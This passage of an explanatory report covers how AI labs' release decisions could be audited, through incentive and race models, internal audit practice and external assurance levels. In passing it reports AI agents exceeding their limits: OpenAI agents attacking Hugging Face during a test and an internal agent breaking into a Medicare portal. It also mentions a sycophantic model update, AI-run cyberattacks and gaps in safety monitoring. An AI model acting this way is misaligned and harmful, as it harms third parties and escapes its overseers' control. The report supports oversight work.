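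A lab that copied Marshall's system would have a worse version of this problem. A manager who launches a product on time looks successful within weeks, but a bad judgement about a rare risk may take years to show, if it ever does. Removing people for poor results would therefore mostly punish delays. An auditor could check for this by comparing the reasons managers lost responsibility over the past two years. If several lost it for missing launch dates and none for skipping a required test, other managers would learn to worry more about delays than about skipped tests.

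People may also leave a role before the results of their decisions are visible. In the Vietnam War, US battalion commanders often served for about six months, and a lab's project leaders can change teams or employers just as quickly.

Leaders of a regulated company can lose their posts over a defective process before it harms anyone. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. An industry body then criticised the owner's management, and the following year the company's president resigned and its chief executive retired early. No American agency licenses AI labs as the commission licenses nuclear plants, so a similar penalty would have to come from a lab's own board.

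### Staff who can leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers with the most reason to complain had switched to lorries, and the railway could survive on public money without them.

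Lab staff can leave unusually easily. California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable, and several companies want the same few thousand people. Four signatories of a July 2026 letter, John Schulman, Shengjia Zhao, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, had worked at OpenAI and by then worked for three of its rivals.

A believable threat to leave strengthens a complaint, especially from someone the lab cannot easily replace. OpenAI's staff made this threat collectively in November 2023. People who turn down a lab can also influence it. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. In his experience, those companies almost always take more interest in a practice once a few candidates have cited it.

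The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that candidates may exaggerate their praise for a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits.

After a critic leaves, colleagues no longer hear the criticism in meetings. Suppose that 20 of a lab's 100 researchers rate its safety habits at 2 out of 7 and the other 80 rate them at 6, for an average of 5.2. If half the critics leave and the lab replaces them with people who rate the habits at 6, the average rises to 5.6, although the habits have not changed. An auditor who compares two years' surveys should therefore check how many people answered both, and should interview those who left.

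Hirschman also noticed that people cannot escape some harms by leaving. An official who resigns over a war, for example, still lives in a country at war. This gives the official a reason to stay and argue, but he may stay too long, because the worse the policy becomes, the more important it seems to have a sensible person inside. A researcher who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe is in the same position, because she would still be in danger after resigning.

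In Hirschman's theory, loyalty keeps people from leaving an organisation too soon, which gives their objections time to have an effect. Many lab staff are more loyal to a mission than to a manager. This can lead them to speak up, but it can also lead them, whatever their superiors think, to oppose a delay that might help a more reckless rival.

Shares can also discourage staff from resigning or objecting. Staff who receive shares over several years lose those they haven't yet received if they resign early, and they gain from a launch that raises the share price. If an employee holds $5 million in shares and expects a delay to cut their value by 3%, an objection that delays the launch could cost her $150,000 even if nobody punishes her. Few army officers or reactor operators face a personal loss of this kind from recommending caution.

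### When a lab gains and everyone else loses

A simple model shows how a lab can gain from a release that is bad for society. Let *b* be the lab's benefit from releasing a model and *l* its own loss if the model causes a disaster. Let *B* and *L* be the total benefit and loss for everyone, including the lab, and let *p* be the probability of disaster. On average:

- the lab gains if *b* > *pl*
- society gains if *B* > *pL*

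Suppose the release earns the lab $5 billion and gives customers another $15 billion in benefits, so the total benefit, *B*, is $20 billion. A disaster would destroy the company, which is worth $100 billion, and cost the world $10 trillion in all. The lab gains if the risk of disaster is below 5/100, or 5%, while society gains only if it is below 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

At a risk of 1%, which lies between the two limits, the lab's expected gain is 5 − 0.01 × 100 = $4 billion, but the expected result for society is 20 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −$80 billion. The lab's managers could calculate *p* honestly and correctly and still make this release.

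The lab's limit is too high whenever *b*/*l* > *B*/*L*, or equivalently *b*/*B* > *l*/*L*. A lab therefore takes too much risk if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the loss. In the example, it receives 25% of the benefit and bears 1% of the loss. A lab can also be too cautious. If it earned 1% of the benefit from a medical model but had to pay for half of any harm, it might hold back a model that society should want.

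Making labs pay for the harm they cause would raise *l*, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. To bring the lab's limit down to 0.2%, *l* would have to be $5 billion / 0.002 = $2,500 billion, which is 25 times what the company is worth.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies already have enough reason to be careful, because people will not want AI agents that disregard their instructions and companies are liable if their systems cause harm (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). In the model's terms, an unsafe product has a lower *b* and a higher *l*.

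This argument is most convincing for faults that customers notice and dislike. Users liked OpenAI's sycophantic update, at least at first. And when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the victim was another company rather than a user choosing between products.

A company can lose no more than its value, but its employees could die in a catastrophe that killed many people. Employees who believe such a catastrophe is possible therefore have a strong personal reason to prevent it. They have less at stake in a cyberattack on strangers, so an auditor should not assume that staff who worry about human extinction will be as careful about smaller disasters.

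### A model of the race between labs

The release model leaves out competitors. In a race, a lab that delays may lose the benefit to a competitor and still suffer if that competitor's AI model causes a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this problem mathematically.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

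A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works and 0 after any disaster, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

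- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won one time in *n* anyway, and is now less safe when it does, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

These balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that value is 1 or more. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them (higher *n*) and when they mind losing more (higher *e*). They take more precautions when *μ* is high, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains little.

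If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks, because they cannot win otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, capped at 1. A leader with a close rival cuts its precautions until the rival no longer finds it worth competing.

The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when *μ* = 2.

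| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they do, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But once teams know their own capability, publishing everyone's can reduce the risk if capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, enmity *e* = 0.5 and importance of capability *μ* = 0.5, publication cuts the risk from 78% to 67%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can slightly lower it if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak team taking risks is then less likely to win.

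The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real labs release many models, learn from one another's mistakes and share the market. It also assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, but real labs may underestimate their risk. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but they help an auditor see which pressures to look for.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, information about capability can increase the danger, whether it concerns a team's own capability or its rivals'. The teams cannot verify one another's precautions or make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements might help teams escape the race, and an auditor could support this by confirming that every lab had kept to an agreed safety level. Publishing how close each lab is to its next breakthrough could make the race worse. An auditor should therefore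 be more willing to publish findings about safeguards than unreleased capability results.

### What labs said in 2026 about slowing down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI added that by default each company had an interest in accelerating as hard as possible, even if humanity would be better off otherwise.

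The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate pause, and some had doubts about slowing down at all. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

The signatories included junior staff, but also Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who help to set the pace they were worried about. When these leaders say that competition prevents them from slowing down, they may be describing a real constraint, but they also benefit from this explanation because it makes them less responsible for the pace.

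Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that limiting the pace of progress would require the other companies to take part, and that the American government would have to exempt them from competition law before they could discuss some of these limits.

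That month the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae points out that Amodei's diagnosis was much the same, though Amodei did not promise to slow down alone. He responded to similar fears by speaking out while staying at the company.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition encourages recklessness but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead might benefit from rules that slow everyone. That is a good reason not to let the leading company write the rules, though it does not make Amodei's argument wrong, and he may be sincere.

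Zuckerberg disagreed with the call for a joint slowdown. He said Meta had delayed its AI assistant, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that labs use, also saw no need for new regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg favours evaluators over slowdown for AI*. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown, so Huang has a stake too.

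Zuckerberg repeated his refusal in October, the week Meta released models he described as level with the best. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) argues that a slowdown is only as strong as its weakest link, so Meta's absence could mean no slowdown at all. That depends on how far behind the company that refuses is. A company two years behind could ignore an agreement for some time without affecting the leaders, but Meta was no longer that far behind.

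On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model without waiting for its rivals. The delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, is meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

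Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or could check when training began, and that the company kept releasing products. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a model by more than a month. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic had postponed something.

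The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's shareholders. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a major stock index had to buy them that day. One day's price can't show how delays affect labs in general, but it casts doubt on the assumption that investors always react badly to delays.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September, Meta's delay and Anthropic's postponement show that a company can slow down for weeks or months even if its rivals do not. The claim that it cannot is more plausible when the pause would last a year or let a rival take the lead permanently. An auditor who reads "we could not wait" in the record of a decision should therefore ask how long the proposed delay was and what the lab knew at the time about its rivals' plans.

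### Which audit questions to keep and which to change

Many audit questions drawn from high-reliability organisations (HROs) and military history are useful whatever motivates a lab's staff. An auditor can trace a warning through a company and find where it was lost without knowing whether the cause was fear, haste or optimism. Signed test records, unannounced drills and a list of past halts are also useful whatever the staff's motives.

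Questions about motives need more adjustment. An army inspector might ask whether junior officers dare to contradict their superiors. Many lab researchers do so daily, so a "yes" reveals little. The auditor could add these checks:

- **Shared optimism.** Ask the people who will approve a release to write down their estimates of its risk separately, before they discuss it, and get estimates from qualified outsiders who have seen the same evidence. If the insiders agree closely with one another but are far below the outsiders, selective hiring or loyalty to the mission may have influenced them.
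- **Money.** Find out how much each approver stood to gain from the launch, and whether a share sale or funding round was approaching. A large holding does not prove bias, but a lab could require at least one approver whose pay does not depend on its share price.
- **Rewards.** Compare the last 20 promotions with the last 20 serious objections. The auditor should look for people who delayed a product and still advanced.
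- **Departures.** Interview people who left a risk team in the year before an important decision, and read what they wrote while they still worked there.
- **Rivals.** Whenever a record cites competition as a reason to proceed, ask for the evidence. A lab may be racing against a launch that its competitor has already postponed.

Fear and obedience still matter in some parts of a lab. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's co-founders hold a narrow majority at their company on most matters, so an employee who disagrees with them has nobody more powerful to appeal to. Senior managers also decide who gets computing power, and researchers without it can do little to prove that a risk is real. Such authority can also serve safety. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work within a few months and was moving more than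 100 others, which would have been hard to do by persuasion alone.

Some staff cannot leave easily. A foreign researcher on an American H-1B work visa usually has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, and contractors who test models or write training tasks may have no shares and little chance of joining a rival. For these people, an army inspector's questions about speaking up may work better than questions designed for a well-paid researcher. The auditor should report their answers separately if the group is large enough to keep each person anonymous.

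## Internal audit inside a lab

Many checks on a lab's decisions require someone with regular access to its records and staff. In most large companies, that job would suit the internal auditors, who are usually employees but answer to the board.

### The three lines

Companies often divide responsibility for risk according to the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association. In a lab, the three lines might be:

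1. Research and product teams, who build and release models. They run the risks and are responsible for managing them.
2. Risk, security and compliance staff, who advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
3. Internal auditors, who check the work of both groups and tell the board whether it is good enough.

The board is responsible for overseeing risk, but most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. If the chief risk officer reports that a release carries little risk, the chief audit executive, who leads internal audit, can tell the directors how far to trust the method behind that estimate. The chief audit executive should not work for the chief risk officer, because she would then be assessing her own boss.

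In 2002, internal auditors at the telecoms company WorldCom found billions of dollars of running costs that it had recorded as investments. Their head, Cynthia Cooper, reported to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, on day-to-day matters. When he asked her to postpone the audit, she went to the chair of the board's audit committee. Within about two weeks, WorldCom had dismissed Sullivan and disclosed $3.8 billion in misstated costs. Cooper could point to accounting rules that WorldCom had broken, whereas an AI lab's auditors will often have to challenge a judgement that no such rule covers.

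### Schuett's argument for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) argues that labs should adopt internal audit, which is already established, before inventing new practices. The paper is a revised version of his 2023 preprint.

Auditors could find weaknesses in a lab's risk management, for example in how it tests its models. Staff may not test for some dangerous abilities, and people who want to launch a model may play down a bad result. Auditors could ask which tests other labs run, and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret results. They could also check whether the lab follows its safety framework, since a pause would cost so much that staff have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are adequate.

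The board would also get information that had not passed through senior management. Schuett cites OpenAI's board crisis, in which directors reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld information. He concedes that nobody can say what internal audit would have changed. Documented findings might at least have helped the directors explain their decision to staff.

Employees could also take concerns to the internal auditors, who are independent of the employees' managers. Company secrets would stay inside the company, which removes the objection that whistleblowing leaks them.

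Schuett concedes that internal audit has several limits. Audits take staff time and can delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT‑4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over the auditors. Finally, auditors need to be skilled, but few people know both AI and internal audit. Schuett suggests hiring from both fields and training each group in the other's work.

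He also cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud. But well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, and the studies cover ordinary businesses, not AI labs.

### Three levels of audit

Schuett left open how a lab would set up such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options, starting with what to audit.

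| Level | What auditors check | Cost | Disruption to releases | How fast findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests and output filters work as the lab claims | High | High | Quickly |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work | Medium | Medium | At a moderate rate |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information | Low | Low | Slowly |
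| All three combined | The whole chain, from the model to the board | High | Medium | Slowly |

The researchers based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. Model audits examine the source of the danger directly, but people keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards, so a good result soon loses its value. They also don't show whether a thief could copy the model. A system audit can show that staff would notice an attempt to misuse the model, but not how often such attempts succeed.

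Governance findings may go out of date sooner at AI labs than Gomez and colleagues expect. They think these findings will last longest because companies seldom change who decides what, but Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, and OpenAI reorganised its safety department that July. A January audit of either company's governance would have needed updating by August.

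### Who should do the work, and how often

An in-house audit team knows the company well and can follow a repair for months, and sensitive files can stay on the lab's own systems. But outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, with established methods. However, it would know less about how the lab works in practice, and the lab would have to share confidential information more widely.

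An outside firm can also have a conflict of interest if it sells the lab other services. A similar concern has arisen over Accenture, which Anthropic is paying to evaluate its safety practices from inside the company. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which an in-house audit chief brings in specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive material can stay with employees. The main difficulty is coordination, since each group may assume the other has checked something. A lab can also change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

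The audit team has to decide how often to revise its plan as well as how often to audit each area. The IIA's standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a quarterly review. Revising the plan takes little beyond the audit chief's time, and it can matter a great deal because risks can change within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

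For the audits themselves, Gomez and colleagues compare four schedules:

- **Annual** audits are normal for high-risk areas in other industries. The study puts the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so roughly three releases would pass between one audit and the next.
- **Quarterly or half-yearly** audits give fresher results but take up a lot of staff time. They make most sense after a serious incident, to check that a repair has lasted.
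- **Ad hoc** reviews respond to something unexpected. They take six to eight weeks and support narrower conclusions.
- **Continuous** auditing uses software to check records automatically. It can find a fault within hours, but somebody also has to audit the software.

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after the crash of July 2026, too soon for even an ad hoc review to have affected the decision. Internal audit is therefore better at finding faults in how a lab makes decisions than at stopping a particular decision.

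### What the auditors may see

Internal auditors normally have access to everything they need. In a lab, that could include a model's weights, which would be extremely dangerous if the wrong people obtained them. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information.

| Kind | Examples | Sensitivity | What auditors cannot do well without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Low | Plan their work or examine governance |
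| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Moderate | Judge whether the lab has designed its controls well |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, messages | Medium to high | Find out whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, code | Highest | Verify claims about the model or its security |

The study proposes tiered access, in which general auditors would read policies and governance documents through the company's ordinary systems. Technical specialists would examine the most sensitive material in a clean room, a workspace with no outside network connection and no way to copy files out. A lab can also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they make. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read the hidden reasoning of two models.

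If a lab withholds important evidence, the auditors should offer "limited assurance" instead of the usual "reasonable assurance", and tell the board what they could not check. Otherwise, directors might mistake a review of the lab's policies for evidence that staff follow them.

### Planning a year's audits

No team can audit everything, so internal auditors concentrate on the largest risks that remain after existing controls. An appendix to the study describes five stages:

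1. **Understand the lab.** The auditors read its strategy, safety framework and public commitments, and find out how much risk the board will accept.
2. **Assess the risks.** They list what could go wrong and rate each risk by likelihood and impact.
3. **List what they could audit.** For each major risk, they trace the steps that lead to harm and mark where a control should interrupt them. For a cyberattack by a customer, these controls include capability tests, the release decision, output filters, misuse monitoring and incident response.
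4. **Write a plan for the board to approve.** The study's example allots 100 days to cyber capability tests, 100 to output filters and 80 to incident response.
5. **Carry out the audits and report.** The auditors check whether each control has a sound design and whether it works in practice. They later confirm that managers have fixed any faults.

The second stage can give rare disasters too low a priority. Auditors often rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A catastrophe with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 then scores 5, while a frequent nuisance with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 2 scores 8. A lab that audited only the highest-scoring risks might never examine its protection against the worst outcome. It could avoid this by also auditing every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

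### An audit of release decisions, from start to finish

The lab and all the figures in this example are invented. The auditors want to know whether the right people made the lab's release decisions with the right information.

The auditors first check each decision against the version of the safety framework in force that day. The framework requires the chief executive and the head of safety to approve every public release and internal deployment. Both must know the test results and their limitations beforehand, and the lab must record any objections. Consequences for bad decisions are one of the four tests of accountability, but the framework has no rule about them, so the auditors report that gap separately.

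The lab's register lists 18 decisions from the past year, six on public releases and 12 on internal deployments. The auditors compare the register with computing logs and find two unregistered internal deployments. They examine these two, all six public releases, and four randomly chosen registered internal deployments.

For each of the ten registered decisions in the sample, the auditors collect the testers' report, the summary that the approvers read, the minutes, the approvals and messages from the week of the decision. They interview testers and approvers separately. Before showing the approvers the testers' report, the auditors ask what they knew about the tests' limitations, because seeing the report first could influence what they remember.

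The audit found that the chief executive and the head of safety had approved all ten decisions. But for three of the six public releases, the summary left out a limitation that the testers had reported. In one case, neither approver knew that the testers had worked for two days instead of the usual ten and thought they had probably underestimated the model.

The auditors find no such fault in the four internal deployments they chose at random, but this says little about the other eight. If three of the 12 had the fault, a random sample of four would miss all three about a quarter of the time:

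(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 0.25

**Cause.** Staff had to submit the summary five days before the decision meeting. In all three cases the testers finished after that deadline, and nobody was responsible for updating the summary. The auditors find no sign that anyone hid the limitations, so this looks like structural secrecy.

The auditors then report to the board's audit committee:

| Part of the report | Entry |
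|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| What went wrong | For three of six public releases, the approvers did not know an important limitation of the tests. |
| Consequence | They may have accepted more risk than they realised. One says she would have asked for another week of testing. |
| Recommendation | The lead tester should confirm the summary on the day of the decision. Without that confirmation, the meeting should not go ahead. |
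| Management's response | Accepted. The head of safety will make the change within 30 days. |

Three months later, the auditors follow up by examining the next five decisions. The lead tester confirmed four of the summaries, but a product manager confirmed the fifth while the lead tester was on holiday. The auditors keep the finding open and tell the committee. If they had closed it as soon as the lab introduced the new rule, they would have missed the fifth case.

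The audit doesn't establish that any of the three models was unsafe. The release after two days of testing still looks like a decision failure, because the approvers could have learned how short the testing was by asking one question.

### When good governance hides a broken control

A lab could pass this audit and still be unsafe, because the auditors checked the decisions but not the safeguards behind them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of governance audits and illustrate it with the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it had not fixed a known flaw in its software.

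In March 2017, Equifax's security staff told colleagues to install a security patch within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on a website where customers disputed errors in their credit records, and a scan failed to detect that it was missing. Attackers got in through that website and took personal data on more than 140 million people.

A US Senate subcommittee later reported that an internal audit at Equifax had found more than 8,500 overdue repairs in 2015, two years before the breach, and that the company never did a follow-up audit. The auditors had found the problem in the right system, so checking technical controls would not have been enough without also checking that managers had made the repairs.

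Anthropic had a similar gap between a decision and a control when its biological-weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations. An auditor reviewing governance might well have approved of the decision to use filters. The auditor would have needed to compare a list of everywhere people used the model with where the filters ran to find the gap. In the illustrative audit, a technical specialist could make this comparison for one important safeguard behind each release.

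### Keeping founders from controlling the auditors

A powerful chief executive can weaken internal audit without ever suppressing a report. He might cut the team's budget, keep it away from secret projects or choose an audit chief who avoids conflict. Auditors who own shares in the lab also stand to gain from a successful launch. Companies usually protect auditors in several ways:

- The board, not the chief executive, appoints and dismisses the audit chief and approves the team's budget and her pay.
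- The audit chief regularly meets directors without executives present.
- Auditors do not examine work for which they were responsible during the previous year.
- Outsiders assess the audit team at least once every five years. A lab that changes as fast as OpenAI or Anthropic would probably need this more often.

A lab could add a rule that auditors' pay must not depend on launches or the share price. But most of these protections rely on directors who will stand up to the founders. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who could refuse if Anthropic's commercial interests conflicted with its mission. The founders kept their narrow majority on general shareholder matters when the company listed in November 2026, so an audit chief there would probably be safer reporting to a committee led by directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust alone had chosen.

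### What Europe expects and what labs have disclosed

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out voluntary commitments that a company can follow to show that it meets them. Commitment 8 deals with responsibility for risk. A large company can satisfy its main requirement by assigning four roles:

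| Role | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Supporting and monitoring those executives | A chief risk officer or similar executive who does not run research or products |
| Telling the board whether risk management is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar person, with the support of internal auditors |

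This arrangement adds the board to the three lines. The Code does not strictly require an internal audit team, because a company may use an "equivalent". The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team get the resources it needed.

The separation between monitoring and research matters for OpenAI too, because one vice president now oversees both safety and research. If that person held the monitoring role, OpenAI could not satisfy the commitment this way, but it may have given the role to someone else.

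Companies that follow the Code must also assess, at least every 12 months, whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have kept to it. Internal auditors would be well placed to do this. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs said they expected these obligations to apply to only about five to 15 companies. Each company describes its division of responsibility in a framework that it gives to the EU's AI Office, but it may publish only a summary, so a lab may have internal audit even if it has not described it publicly.

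Schuett found that no leading lab seemed to have an internal audit function, based on public information, though he noted that some might not have disclosed theirs. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have internal auditors overseen by board committees, as large listed companies normally do. But such teams often concentrate on finance and compliance, so their existence does not show that anyone audits decisions about models. Anthropic has a team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, which is part of what an internal auditor might do, but the team would count as internal audit in Schuett's sense only if it reported to the board.

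Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. According to the accord's text, published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will "empower an internal team" to ensure that its controls work and that "any issues are remediated". An independent board committee will receive reports from internal and external auditors.

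This comes close to promising internal audit, but the same team may both check the controls and repair them. Auditors who design a repair will later have to judge their own work. A lab could avoid this by requiring managers to repair the controls they are in charge of and having auditors only confirm that the repairs work.

The accord also leaves the companies to develop common standards, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method. In the meantime, a lab could publish its audit team's terms of reference, name the person in charge and state how many release decisions the team examined each year. Publishing these details would not help a rival or an attacker.

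## External audits of a lab's decisions

Internal auditors may know a lab well, but the lab employs them, so outsiders have reason to doubt their reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that internal audit is not independent enough to give credible assurance by itself. It proposes that independent organisations use confidential evidence to check labs' claims about safety and security, and judge each lab's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already assess labs and could gain work if the proposal were adopted.

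A December 2025 survey found that most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer, and that few examined how a company managed risk.

### Why the company is the unit of audit

An audit can be accurate about one model and still mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which people treat a finding about one part as if it settled the question for the whole. They describe four kinds:

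- **Portfolio blindness:** auditors examine the best-known system and miss a riskier one. An audit of the public version of ChatGPT in June 2026 would have said little about the internal agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.
- **Configuration drift:** the lab changes the tools, filters or instructions around a model after the audit. A chatbot that was harmless when it could only write text may become dangerous once it can also send emails.
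- **Non-compositional safety:** parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. An agent that poses little danger by itself may pose much more if it can exchange messages with hundreds of others, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.
- **Boundary mismatch:** auditors test the security of the public product while the lab's research systems are easier to break into. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any of the filters that the auditors had approved.

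To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the lab's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance together. For example, if the hardware records show more computing than the lab can explain, the lab may have trained a model that the auditors don't know about. Governance includes who makes decisions and what incentives people had when they wrote the documents the auditors are reading.

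Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to make a similar case. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

The same people, following the same rules, make many of a lab's decisions, so an auditor who finds a fault in one release process has probably learned something about the next release too. A customer choosing between two chatbots may still reasonably care more about the chatbots than about the companies.

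### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an audit. At higher levels, auditors see more information and accept fewer claims without checking them. The dates and costs below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What auditors see | What they take on trust | What they might conclude | When feasible | Cost |
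|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, an organisation chart and written statements, usually over a few weeks | Most of what the company tells them | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems, decision records, past incidents and staff from different departments, over months | That their samples are typical and the company is not deceiving them | The lab's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own rule for this release. | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
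| AAL-3, high | Every model, process and relevant message, over years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The lab has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The lab has kept to an agreed restriction, even if it tried to evade it. | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

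The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for any company whose models are within a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They assumed that large investments would begin soon when they set dates for these top two levels.

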